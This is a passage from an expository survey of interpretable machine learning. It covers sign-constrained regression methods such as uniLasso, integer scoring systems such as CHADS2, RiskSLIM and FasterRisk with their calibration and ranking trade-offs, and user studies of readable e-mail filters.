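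When the assumption about signs fails, the constraint can make the model worse. On the housing data it raised the error by 16%. It also lowered R² on the full data from 0.740 to 0.698, so the reversed signs probably carried real information. Pazzani and Bay don't list the variables whose signs reversed, but a variable such as distance from work could cause this. Houses further out may cost more on average because the suburbs are pleasant, while buyers comparing similar houses pay less for the one with the longer journey. In the kidney stone data, where the sign also reversed, the constraint would set the coefficient of keyhole surgery to zero, and the equation would show no difference between the operations.

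Mean coefficient regression had the highest error on every data set except mortality, where it was slightly better than ordinary regression. For car mileage, its error was almost three times that of any other method.

### Which equations baseball fans preferred

To find out which equations people would accept, Pazzani and Bay recruited 47 undergraduates from an artificial intelligence course who said they were somewhat or very familiar with baseball. The students imagined that they were agents representing a player, and saw 15 equations one at a time in random order. Each of the five methods had produced three of the equations from different random subsets of the data. The students rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, how willing they would be to use each equation as a rough estimate of a player's salary.

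| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Mean coefficient | 0.85 |
| Independent sign | 0.60 |
| Independent sign, stepwise | −0.11 |
| Ordinary | −0.82 |
| Stepwise | −1.09 |

A difference between two averages was significant if it was at least 0.706. Independent sign regression therefore did significantly better than ordinary regression, and its stepwise version did significantly better than ordinary stepwise regression. The top two methods did not differ significantly.

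The students also seem to have disliked short equations. The independent sign equations typically used four to six of the eight variables and scored 0.72 higher than their stepwise versions, just above the threshold. The stepwise equation from the full data uses only runs and runs batted in, and a fan might well refuse to estimate a salary without considering home runs. Pazzani and Bay suggest that ignoring many variables may make people less willing to use an equation. They did not set out to test this, but it goes against the common assumption that people prefer the shortest model.

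The method with the highest average rating was also a poor predictor. For baseball, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about $983,000 with mean coefficients and $925,000 with independent sign regression. The students saw only the equations, so they could not tell. Their ratings measure acceptance, and a designer who relied on them alone could choose a worse model. Even the best average was below 1 on a scale that went up to 3. Students earning course credit may also judge differently from agents with money at stake.

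### Learning a weight for each variable

Pazzani and Bay left open whether a linear model could predict as well as ordinary regression, have the right signs and still use every variable. They thought that methods for combining correlated models might help, and cited a 1993 report by Michael LeBlanc and Robert Tibshirani. Tibshirani later helped to develop uniLasso, the main subject of the paper by Chatterjee and colleagues. It also combines single-variable predictions and fixes the signs, but it aims to use few variables:

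1. Fit a separate regression for each variable. For each case, repeat this fit without that case and predict its outcome. These are the leave-one-out predictions.
2. Treat each variable's leave-one-out predictions as a new variable. Fit a lasso to these new variables that allows no negative weights, and choose λ by cross-validation.
3. Multiply each variable's coefficient from the first step by its weight from the second.

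Because no weight is negative, a variable's final coefficient either is zero or has the same sign as when the variable is used alone. Mean coefficient regression corresponds to giving every variable the same weight, one divided by the number of variables. uniLasso learns the weights from the data, so it can reduce a variable's weight or set it to zero when the variable mostly repeats what another one contributes.

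The procedure also penalises weak predictors more heavily. Let βⱼ be the coefficient of variable j on its own, θⱼ its weight and γⱼ = βⱼθⱼ its final coefficient. If we leave aside the leave-one-out step and use the ordinary single-variable fits, the prediction is a constant plus the sum of θⱼβⱼxⱼ, which is the same as the sum of γⱼxⱼ. Since θⱼ can't be negative, it equals |γⱼ|/|βⱼ|. The lasso penalty on the weights is therefore

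λ × (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) = λ × (|γ₁|/|β₁| + |γ₂|/|β₂| + … + |γₙ|/|βₙ|)

In an ordinary lasso, a final coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.1λ to the penalty for any variable. Here it adds 0.17λ for runs, whose coefficient is 0.6 when fitted alone, and 0.25λ for doubles, whose coefficient alone is 0.4. It adds 2λ for a variable whose coefficient alone is just 0.05.

uniLasso makes it easier than the lasso does to drop weak variables without shrinking strong ones too much. Suppose two uncorrelated variables have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2 on their own. The lasso subtracts the same amount from both, so if it shrinks the first to 0.5, it shrinks the second to 0.1. uniLasso subtracts λ/|βⱼ|, where βⱼ is the variable's coefficient on its own. With λ = 0.06, it subtracts 0.1 from the first, which again leaves 0.5. For the second, λ/|βⱼ| is 0.3, which is more than the coefficient itself, so that variable drops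 out.

Non-negative least squares has no such penalty, so it drops a variable only when a coefficient with the permitted sign would not improve the fit. If we set λ to zero in uniLasso and skip the leave-one-out step, we get this method, with the signs taken from the data as in independent sign regression. The non-negative garrote, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1995, is closer to uniLasso because it also multiplies starting coefficients by non-negative weights and limits the sum of the weights. But its starting coefficients come from an ordinary least-squares regression on all the variables. For doubles, the garrote would start from −0.22 and could shrink that coefficient or remove it, but never make it positive. These starting coefficients are also not unique when there are more variables than cases.

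### Why leaving cases out makes the equation shorter

The leave-one-out step removes many variables. Suppose a variable has no relationship with length of stay. Its best prediction for each of the six hospital patients is then the average stay of the other five. That average is 4.4 days when we leave out patient F, who stayed ten days, and 6 days when we leave out patient A, who stayed two. The patient with the longest stay gets the lowest prediction, so the leave-one-out predictions of a useless variable correlate negatively with the outcome. They could improve the fit only with a negative weight, which the second step forbids.

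Chatterjee and colleagues show that this happens when a variable's correlation with the outcome is below about √(2/n), where n is the number of cases. With 300 cases, the limit is 0.08. The second step considers all the variables together, so in practice it usually, but not always, drops those below the limit.

In simulations with 300 cases and 1,000 variables, the lasso selected 54 variables on average, uniLasso selected 15, and uniLasso without the leave-one-out step selected 37. Their errors on new cases were similar, at 0.55, 0.59 and 0.61. However, the simulated outcome depended on 100 of the variables, so uniLasso missed at least 85 of them on average. A short uniLasso equation can therefore leave out many variables that matter.

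A study of 559 proteins and other markers in 81 people, 61 of them with cancer, provides an example. The lasso chose 12 markers, two of which had the opposite sign from when they were used alone. uniLasso chose nine markers with no reversals, and made three errors on the test patients compared with the lasso's four. Chatterjee and colleagues call the uniLasso model more credible, but they did not ask any doctors. The two reversed markers were by far the weakest when used alone, so their original signs may have been due to chance. For markers this weak, the data give little indication of which sign an expert should expect.

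uniLasso can also make the choice of variables more stable. Chatterjee and colleagues modelled the prices of 205 cars and repeated the analysis on 50 random divisions of the data. They compared every pair of models, dividing the number of variables that both used by the number that either used. The median was over 80% for uniLasso and about 60% for the lasso, with similar errors on new cases. An expert who checks an equation this year is therefore more likely to recognise next year's version.

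### A million genetic variants

In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2026) applied uniLasso to data on 336,442 people and about 1.08 million genetic variants from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and health records. Variants close together on a chromosome are often strongly correlated, and signs tend to flip when variables are strongly correlated.

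| | Height | Body mass index | Coronary heart disease | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors, lasso | 55,038 | 33,076 | 2,615 | 5,556 |
| Predictors, uniLasso | 34,256 | 18,833 | 1,009 | 3,030 |
| Sign reversals in the lasso | 6,698 | 103 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy, lasso | 0.713 | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.619 |
| Accuracy, uniLasso | 0.707 | 0.103 | 0.757 | 0.620 |

Accuracy is R² for height and body mass index, and ranking accuracy (AUC) for the two diseases. uniLasso used 38% to 61% fewer predictors and was about as accurate, except on body mass index, where it lost about an eighth of an already low R². The accuracy figures include the contributions of age and sex, so the variants alone don't explain 71% of the variation in height.

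About 12% of the lasso's coefficients for height had reversed signs, but almost none did for the other three outcomes. Only two predictors in the model of heart disease had the wrong sign, so the sign constraint can't have removed 1,600 of them. Most of the reduction must come from the heavier penalty on weak variables and the leave-one-out step. The shorter models are still far too long for anyone to read. They might help a geneticist decide which variants to study first, but very different selections can predict almost equally well, and only about 30% of the variants chosen by either the lasso or uniLasso were chosen by both.

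Richland and colleagues also took the signs and penalty weights from FinnGen, a Finnish collection of similar size, and fitted the final equation to the British data. This version was more accurate than standard uniLasso on all four outcomes, and its accuracy was never more than 0.001 below the lasso's. FinnGen supplied only the results of single-variant regressions, so it did not have to share anyone's records. Taking the expected signs from a separate group of people also guards against chance results better than taking them from the same data.

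### Variables that work together

A variable may matter only in combination with another, as with the two drugs that cured patients who took exactly one of them. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (Echarghaoui and Tibshirani, 2026) extends uniLasso to such cases. For every pair of variables, the method fits a small regression with the two variables and their product, and tests whether the product adds anything. It ranks the pairs by p-value and keeps those before the largest gap. It then runs uniLasso on the single variables and the remaining products. A second version fits the single variables first and then adds products with an ordinary lasso, which does not constrain the signs of their coefficients.

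A dataset on HIV drug resistance covers 69 mutations, which form 2,346 possible pairs. Both versions selected 24 mutations and the same four pairs. In simulations, their equations had 10 to 12 terms on average, while those from Glinternet, an established method for interactions, averaged more than 6,000. The shorter equations explained 30% to 33% of the variation in new data and included about half of the true terms. Glinternet explained 35% of the variation and included three quarters of the true terms.

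The sign of a variable's coefficient is harder to interpret when the variable also appears in a product. Suppose we subtract each variable's average, and then x₁ has a coefficient of 0.2 and its product with x₂ has a coefficient of 0.3. If x₂ averages 2, writing the equation in the original units changes the coefficient of x₁ to 0.2 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.4. This is the effect of x₁ when x₂ is zero, and the effect at the average of x₂ is still +0.2. The method constrains the sign at the average, so an expert who reads the equation in the original units may still find an unexpected sign.

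### When uniLasso does worse than the lasso

uniLasso depends on the assumption that each important variable has the same sign alone as it has alongside the others. This is sure to hold if variables with effects in the same direction never correlate negatively, and variables with opposite effects never correlate positively. Chatterjee and colleagues constructed an example that breaks this condition. The first variable, x₁, has a variance of 1, and x₂ is x₁ plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The outcome is

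y = x₁ − 0.5x₂ + error

where the error has a variance of 0.25. The other 18 variables are irrelevant. In their simulations with 100 cases, uniLasso had about twice the lasso's error on new cases.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe the sign of x₂ on its own as positive, but its covariance with y is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. It is a suppressor, like reading ability in the mechanics example. A method that selects variables by how well each predicts y alone will therefore discard it. The best equation with both variables has an error variance of 0.25, while the best with x₁ alone has twice that, 0.5.

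The lasso also did much better when the data contained little noise. In these simulations, all 1,000 variables correlated positively with one another, but some true coefficients were positive and others negative. Many important variables, taken on their own, must therefore have had a misleading sign or almost no correlation with the outcome. When the noise was stronger, the two methods had similar errors, probably because the lasso could no longer estimate these variables' coefficients well enough to benefit from them.

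An independent comparison found a larger gap. Das (2026), in *Bayesian Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Ultra-High-Dimensional Data*, simulated data with ten relevant variables. Neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.5 and often had effects in opposite directions. The second variable had a coefficient of −2, but its neighbours' positive effects almost exactly cancelled its correlation with the outcome. With 100 cases and 200 variables, the lasso found 99% of the relevant variables and had a prediction error of 0.051, while uniLasso found 45% and had an error of 0.334. With 100,000 variables, uniLasso had the lower prediction error, but more than 90% of the variables it selected were irrelevant.

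An analyst can detect the problem by comparing the cross-validated errors of the two methods. Chatterjee and colleagues also propose a "polish", which fits an ordinary lasso to uniLasso's residuals and adds the result to the equation. In their example, this restored x₂ with its negative coefficient but also added some irrelevant variables. The polish can reintroduce sign violations, but an expert can see which variables it added and how much they reduced the error.

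Das offers a Bayesian alternative that uses a variable's correlation with the outcome only to decide how strongly to shrink its coefficient, leaving the sign free. The method learns from the data how much to rely on these correlations. In the same simulation with 200 variables, it found 99% of the relevant variables. About a fifth of the variables it selected were irrelevant, compared with three quarters for the lasso. It took about a minute, while the lasso and uniLasso each took less than a tenth of a second. It would suit a researcher who wants to find suppressors, but a hospital that needs an equation without unexpected signs would still have to check every coefficient.

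## How can a linear model be reduced to points that a person can add up?

Coefficients such as 0.83 and 1.45 are hard to use without a calculator, even for a doctor who agrees with the sign of each one. A scoring system is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, so a person can add them up by hand. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back to at least 1928, when Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole.

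CHADS₂, the stroke score that Letham and colleagues compared with their rule lists, has five yes-or-no items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or older | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or mini-stroke | 2 |

A second table turns the total into a risk of stroke. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give these figures:

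| Total | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a past mini-stroke, but no diabetes or heart failure, gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which means a risk of 8.5%. Her doctor can see at once that a similar patient with normal blood pressure would have 3 points and a risk of 5.9%. The score's name helps the doctor remember the items, since each letter stands for one and the 2 is a reminder that the stroke item counts double.

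A panel of experts chose the items and points in CHADS₂ without fitting them to data. CHADS₂ still ranked patients almost as well as the learned lists did in the comparison by Letham and colleagues.

### Why equal weights can predict well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) collected evidence that the exact weights often matter little. He compared people's predictions with those of three kinds of linear model: one with the same weight for every variable, one with random weights that had the expected signs, and ordinary regression tested on new cases. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the outcome.

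| Outcome | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 variables) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 variables) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 variables) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat human judgement on all three problems and beat regression on two. Regression predicted better on the third, which had the most data, at 78 patients per variable. The grades problem had only nine students per variable, and fitted weights are unstable in samples that small. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 cases per variable to predict new cases better than equal weights.

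He describes the best weights as lying on a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. We can check this with the earlier case of two uncorrelated variables, where regression gave weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and explained 52% of the variation. These weights are also the variables' correlations with the outcome, so the sum of the two variables has a correlation with the outcome of

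(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂) = 1 / √2 = 0.71

so equal weights explain 50%. One variable should have had one and a half times the weight of the other, and ignoring this loses two percentage points.

If the correlation between the two variables is 0.8, as in the earlier example with doubles and runs, the same formula gives 0.53. Equal weights explain 28% of the variation, while runs alone explain 36%. Adding a variable that mostly repeats another makes the total worse, and equal weights can't correct for it. The method therefore depends on someone choosing the variables well.

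Dawes thought that experts know which variables matter and in which direction, but combine them badly. He cites a 1972 study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. Equal weights work when an expert has supplied the variables and their signs, and when the variables are on a common scale, as yes-or-no items largely are.

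The correlations in these studies measure how well a model ranks people. They don't measure calibration. In a well-calibrated score, about 8.5% of the patients given a stroke risk of 8.5% go on to have a stroke.

### What rounding does to a fitted model

Where there are enough data to fit weights, the traditional way to get points is to round the coefficients of a logistic regression. This kind of regression predicts a probability. It adds up a weighted sum s, including a constant, and converts it with the formula

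risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Adding 1 to the sum multiplies the odds of the outcome by e, or about 2.7.

Liu and colleagues give an example of a lasso-penalised model whose six largest coefficients are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three features drop out of the score, although their coefficients add up to 0.85, almost as much as the second coefficient, which is rounded up to a whole point.

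Multiplying all the coefficients by the same number before rounding can keep the small ones from rounding to zero. If we multiply by 3.45, so that the largest becomes 5, they round to 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. But the points are on a different scale, so the formula gives the wrong risks unless we divide the total by 3.45. The next table shows what happens if the constant in the original model is −2, which becomes −7 after multiplying and rounding.

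| Items the patient has | Fitted model | Rounded | Multiplied and rounded | The same, with the total divided by 3.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Only the first | 37% | 27% | 12% | 36% |
| Only the last three | 24% | 12% | 5% | 30% |
| All six | 88% | 73% | over 99.9% | 91% |

Plain rounding gives a patient with the last three items the same risk as a patient with none. Multiplying the weights before rounding separates the two patients again, but makes low risks far too low and high risks far too high. A researcher who checked only the ranking would not notice these errors, because dividing every total by the same number does not change the patients' order.

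Some widely used medical scores were made this way. The developers of SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, generally multiplied each coefficient by ten and rounded the result, as quoted in Ustun and Rudin's *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015).

### Select, regress and round

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, turned this practice into a standard procedure. The user chooses the largest number of items, k, and the largest weight, M:

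1. Select k variables by forward stepwise regression.
2. Fit a lasso-penalised logistic regression to these variables.
3. Multiply every coefficient by M, divide by the largest absolute coefficient, and round to the nearest whole number.

In their main example, judges in a large American city decide whether to release defendants without conditions before trial or require bail. The researchers chose two variables already known to be important, age and earlier failures to appear in court, and used regression and rounding to set the points. A defendant gets 8 points if aged 18 to 20, 6 if aged 21 to 25, 4 if aged 26 to 30, 2 if aged 31 to 50, and none if older. One earlier failure to appear adds 6 points, two add 8, three add 9, and four or more add 10. One possible rule releases everyone with a total below 10.5. A 28-year-old who has missed court once has 10 points and is released, while a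 23-year-old with the same record has 12 and must post bail.

Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with 69% under the judges, and that the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 variables did almost no better. However, nobody can observe what a defendant would have done after a different decision, so the researchers had to estimate these outcomes with another model. The estimates could be wrong if judges had relied on something missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner. To test this, the researchers assumed hidden factors of various strengths. The estimated rate typically changed by half a percentage point, and by about one point in a more extreme case.

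On 22 public data sets, scores with at most five items and weights from −3 to 3 had an average ranking accuracy (AUC) of 0.87. Logistic regression with all the variables, 38 on average, did about as well, and random forests reached 0.92. Rounding the weights lowered the AUC by less than one percentage point.

To explain why so little is lost, Jung and colleagues treat simplification as random noise added to the scores of a full model. They assume that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by that variance, then

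AUC of the simple score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the full model has an AUC of 0.90 and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the scores, the simple score still reaches 0.87. If the variances are equal, it falls to 0.82. Jung and colleagues consider this comparable, but a hospital might not. The formula also concerns only ranking, so it doesn't show that rounding leaves the risks correct.

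### Searching the whole-number weights directly

Ustun and Rudin avoid rounding by searching only among whole-number weights. Their first method, SLIM, looks for the weights with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of non-zero weights

Each weight must be a whole number within limits such as −10 and 10. The program minimizes the same objective as CORELS, but with items in place of rules. A further penalty, too small to affect accuracy or the number of items, makes the program choose weights of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2 when both give the same predictions. According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), Ustun and Rudin reported that the program ran in under ten minutes on 1,922 cases.

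SLIM gives a yes-or-no answer but does not estimate risk. It also does not seem to classify better than rounding. When Jung and colleagues ran it on their 22 data sets, allowing up to six hours per model, its average accuracy was 86%, the same as for select, regress and round. Even on the seven data sets where SLIM found a provably best solution, the two methods performed almost identically.

The case for an exact search is stronger when people need risks. RiskSLIM, the method in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, replaces the share of misclassified cases with the logistic loss:

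average of −log(probability given to what actually happened) + λ × number of non-zero weights

If a patient has a stroke, a score that gave her a risk of 12.5% has a loss of 2.08, using natural logarithms, and one that gave her 50% has a loss of 0.69. If she doesn't have a stroke, the losses are 0.13 and 0.69. A score whose risks are too high or too low will therefore have a higher average loss than one whose risks are correct.

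With 36 variables and weights from −5 to 5, there are about 38 billion scores with exactly five items, even before choosing the constant. RiskSLIM avoids checking them all by using the shape of the logistic loss, which curves upwards like a bowl. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else, and the program uses such planes as a cheap approximation:

1. Divide the possible weights into regions. In each region, minimise the approximation plus the penalty, allowing fractional weights. No whole-number score in the region can have a lower objective than this minimum.
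2. Discard the region if its minimum is no better than the best score found so far. Otherwise, divide it further.
3. Whenever a solution consists of whole numbers, calculate its true loss and add a new plane at that point, which makes the approximation more accurate.
4. Stop when no regions are left, which proves that the best score found is optimal, or when time runs out.

An expert can add constraints to the search. The simplest constraints limit the number of items or allow a weight to be only positive or only negative. Others might limit the score to three age thresholds, require it to include high blood pressure if it includes sex, or require it to assign a particular group of patients a risk of at least 90%. If the search finishes and the best score is still poor on the training data, the expert knows the constraints are too strict and a better search would not help.

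### Size, ranking and calibration

Ustun and Rudin used six data sets to compare RiskSLIM with three ways of rounding a logistic regression. All the scores had at most five items and weights from −5 to 5. Each cell in the table gives the calibration error and then the AUC, both from cross-validation. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated risk and the observed share among people with the same total.

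| Outcome | Rounded | Multiplied and rounded | All weights 1 or −1 | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 10.5%, 0.787 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 25.4%, 0.814 | 2.6%, 0.854 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5%, 0.832 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 8.5%, 0.842 | 5.0%, 0.843 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 22.1%, 0.890 | 8.0%, 0.951 | 19.9%, 0.969 | 1.8%, 0.989 |
| Rearrest after prison | 7.3%, 0.555 | 24.2%, 0.692 | 21.8%, 0.698 | 2.4%, 0.699 |
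| Spam | 15.0%, 0.620 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 33.4%, 0.861 | 11.7%, 0.928 |
| Response to a sales call | 2.6%, 0.574 | 11.2%, 0.700 | 6.2%, 0.715 | 1.3%, 0.760 |

For rearrest, equal weights ranked people as well as RiskSLIM did, as Dawes would have expected, but the predicted risks were off by 22 percentage points on average. RiskSLIM's score for rearrest also gives every item a weight of 1 or −1, so whole-number weights did not cause this error. RiskSLIM's calibration error is much lower because the program chose the items and the constant to make the risks fit the data.

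A low calibration error also does not show that a score can tell people apart. In the final model for sales calls, plain rounding removed every item and gave everyone a risk of 11.9%. Since 11.3% of the people had responded, its calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%, the lowest of any method.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the traditional methods, since developers usually adjust a score by hand and may recalculate the risk for each total. Ustun and Rudin tried fitting a new curve from totals to risks. This reduced the calibration error, but could not help where people with a higher total had a lower observed risk. They also built a stronger method for comparison, which fits 1,100 logistic regressions, rounds each one, adjusts the points to reduce the loss and keeps the best result. It matched RiskSLIM's AUC on the income and sales data and came within about 2.5 percentage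 points on the others. A method can therefore produce a good score without an exact search, as long as it checks the loss after rounding.

RiskSLIM had 20 minutes for each data set. It proved its score optimal for breast cancer and mushrooms, but for spam the best possible objective could still have been up to 27.8% lower than the one it found.

### A seizure score for intensive care

Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a score to predict which intensive care patients were likely to have a seizure in the next 24 hours. Staff monitor these patients' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The data came from 5,427 recordings at 41 hospitals, with 87 variables, and a seizure followed in 12.5% of cases. The doctors planned to choose treatments based on the predicted risk, so that risk had to be well calibrated. They also wanted the score to use at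 most six items, each adding or subtracting points in agreement with medical knowledge.

The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, gives one point each for an earlier seizure and four features of the recording, such as a pattern that repeats more than twice a second. A fifth feature, brief rhythmic discharges, adds two points. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk below 5%, and totals of 1 to 5 correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. In cross-validation, the AUC was 0.819 and the calibration error was 2.7%.

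The doctors then asked for a quicker version, because some items required them to check many patterns. They limited it to four items and added rules about which variables could appear together. The best score under these constraints had an AUC of 0.801, compared with about 0.75 for the best rounded score that met them all. A logistic regression with 29 variables and no such constraints reached 0.844. A fifth item raised the score's AUC to 0.816, but the doctors decided that the gain did not justify the extra time at the bedside. These figures show how each requirement affected predictions on the recordings, but not whether doctors who use the score treat patients better.

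### Choosing among near-equal scores

RiskSLIM returns one score, but there may be others that predict almost as well and that an expert would prefer. FasterRisk produces a collection of scores in three stages:

1. Build a logistic regression one variable at a time, keeping the ten best models at each size instead of only the best one. The coefficients may be fractions but must stay between limits such as −5 and 5.
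2. Replace one variable in the best model with another and refit. Keep the new model if its loss is at most 30% higher. Repeat with other variables.
3. Multiply the coefficients of each model by up to 20 different numbers and round them. Keep the version with the lowest loss, and divide its total by the same number when calculating the risk.

In the third stage, the program rounds one coefficient at a time, accounting for its earlier rounding errors. If it has rounded one coefficient down, it may round a related one up to compensate. Dividing the total also allows smaller steps between risks. In 2HELPS2B, one more point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which is why the risk jumps from 27% to 50%. In one of the FasterRisk scores for breast cancer, a point multiplies the odds by only about 1.4.

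That score predicts whether a lump is malignant in patients having a biopsy. It gives 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin, 3 for being 60 or older, −2 for an oval shape and −5 for a sharply defined margin. A second score from the same data drops the oval shape and adds 1 point for being 45 or older, with the other points unchanged. Their AUCs on the test data were 0.853 and 0.859, so there is little reason to prefer either for its accuracy.

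The two scores can still disagree about a patient. For a 50-year-old with an irregular lump and none of the other features, they give similar risks, 64.8% and 65.4%. If the lump is oval instead, the risks are 22.8% and 34.6%. A radiologist who considers an oval shape reassuring has a reason to choose the first score.

Liu and colleagues found that FasterRisk took minutes at most and had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM in most of their comparisons, mainly because multipliers allow many more combinations of weights. RiskSLIM often failed to finish within 15 minutes, and on one set of credit data it never finished in that time for scores with more than one item. Rudin helped to develop both methods, so the comparison was not between rival groups. FasterRisk can't prove that its scores are optimal, however. The user can limit the number of items and the range of each weight, which is enough to fix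 the signs. For more complicated requirements, such as the doctors' rules about which variables could appear together, an expert would have to search FasterRisk's collection of scores for one that happens to meet them.

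## Which form of text classifier are people willing to use?

Text classifiers can be harder to read than medical scoring systems, which have only a handful of items that doctors already understand. A text classifier may have a variable for every word, and many of those words mean little on their own. Researchers have often studied this problem with e-mail filters, which sort messages by the words they contain. Users have good reason to check a filter before trusting it, because a bad one can throw away important mail.

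### Keyword rules that a user can edit

Cohen (1996), in *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail*, argued for filters made of keyword rules. One of his examples recognises calls for papers (notices inviting researchers to submit work to a conference). It accepts a message if the subject line contains "cfp" and either "95" or "1995", or if the body contains "call" and "papers". Cohen believed that users would find such rules fairly easy to understand and change, and that they would need to change them as their interests and mail changed. When 1996 came, for example, a user could keep this filter working by replacing "95" with "96".

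The usual alternative gave every word a weight. In the version Cohen tested, a word counts for more if it is frequent in a message and rare in the rest of the mail. The program adds up the weighted words of the messages in a category and subtracts those of the other messages. It assigns a new message to the category if the message's words are close enough to the result. Cohen trained this method and RIPPER on samples of different sizes and checked at each size whether one made significantly fewer errors on new messages.

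| Mail | Rules better | Word weights better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk announcements | 70 | 3 | 102 |
| Folders from a research visit | 68 | 52 | 2,893 |
| Folders of a journal editor | 161 | 184 | 547 |
| Folders of a conference chair | 146 | 355 | 993 |
| Filters of three other users | 132 | 21 | 331 |

Rules did best on talk announcements, most of which contain obvious words such as "abstract" and "speaker". Word weights did better on the conference chair's folders, but the two methods agreed on nearly 98% of the test messages there. The last row is the most relevant to Cohen's argument. Its three users were computer scientists who had been moving certain kinds of messages by hand, usually because they found it hard to write accurate rules for them. RIPPER learned rules for these categories from the messages they had moved.

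These results show that keyword rules lose little accuracy on this kind of mail. The experiments don't test Cohen's belief about users, since nobody in them had to read or edit a learned rule.

### One message and three filters

In *Representation of Electronic Mail Filtering Profiles*, Pazzani (2000) tested whether people were willing to use such rules. He collected 193 messages sent to a faculty member, 100 unwanted and 93 important. Separating them was harder than catching junk mail, because the unwanted messages included talk announcements and calls for papers that resembled the important ones.

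He trained three kinds of filter on these messages. RIPPER produced eight rules for discarding mail, and messages that matched none went through to the faculty member. A perceptron, an algorithm that corrects its weights when it misclassifies an example, produced a linear model with 30 weighted words. The third filter was a prototype classifier with seven words for unwanted mail and eight for important mail.

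Suppose a student writes, "I have a problem with the homework. Can you see me before my business class?" This message is invented, but the filters applied to it in the table are the ones Pazzani printed.

| Filter | What it finds in the message | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "business" and "you", which together match a rule | Discard |
| Linear model | business +7, my +1, I −5, problem −5, homework −2, me −10, constant −1; total −15 | Forward |
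| Prototypes | One word from the discard list (business) and three from the forward list (I, problem, me) | Forward |

The rules discard a message that the faculty member would presumably want. If the student had written "Could we meet" instead of "Can you see me", no rule would have matched. The other two filters are less sensitive to wording. Adding or deleting any single word in this message would not change either filter's decision.

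The linear model has a different problem, a sign violation like those in the baseball equations. It gives "com" a weight of −3, which counts towards forwarding a message, although "com" occurs much more often in unwanted mail. This probably happens because "com" often appears with "http", which has a weight of +8.

A prototype classifier is also a linear model. Each word on the discard list has a weight of 1, each word on the forward list has a weight of −1, and the filter discards the message if the total is above zero. This makes it an equal-weight model like those Dawes studied. A reader can see at once which class each word supports and only has to count words.

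### Learning the two lists

Pazzani first tried to build the lists from the words that best distinguished the two classes when scored individually, but the resulting filters were inaccurate. One likely reason is that such a list fills up with words that occur together, such as "http", "www" and "com", and equal weights then count the same evidence three times. He therefore used a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidate solutions by recombining the better ones:

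1. Choose the 128 most informative words. Represent each message as 128 bits, with a 1 for every word it contains.
2. Represent a pair of prototypes as 256 bits, 128 for the discard list and 128 for the forward list. Create 100 pairs, each by joining a random unwanted message to a random important one.
3. Score each pair by its accuracy on the training messages.
4. Pick two pairs, favouring those with higher scores, and combine parts of both into a new pair. Replace each bit with a random one with a probability of 0.005.
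5. After making 100 new pairs, keep the best 100 of the old and new ones together.
6. Stop after 100 generations, or after ten without any improvement, and return the best pair.

There are about 10⁷⁷ possible pairs of lists, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best pair. Its score doesn't penalize long lists or reward meaningful words. The lists probably stay short because each one starts as the words of a single real message. Pazzani reports that the method was about as accurate as two established text classifiers, but gives no figures.

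### What 133 students were willing to use

The raters were 133 computing students at the University of California, Irvine, who received extra course credit. They imagined that they were the faculty member's assistants and first sorted 40 messages each, finding out after each one whether their decision was right. Only 15 students made fewer than two mistakes in the first ten messages, but 81 did in the last ten. The students then saw nine filters in random order and rated from −3 to +3 how willing they would be to use each one for the same decisions.

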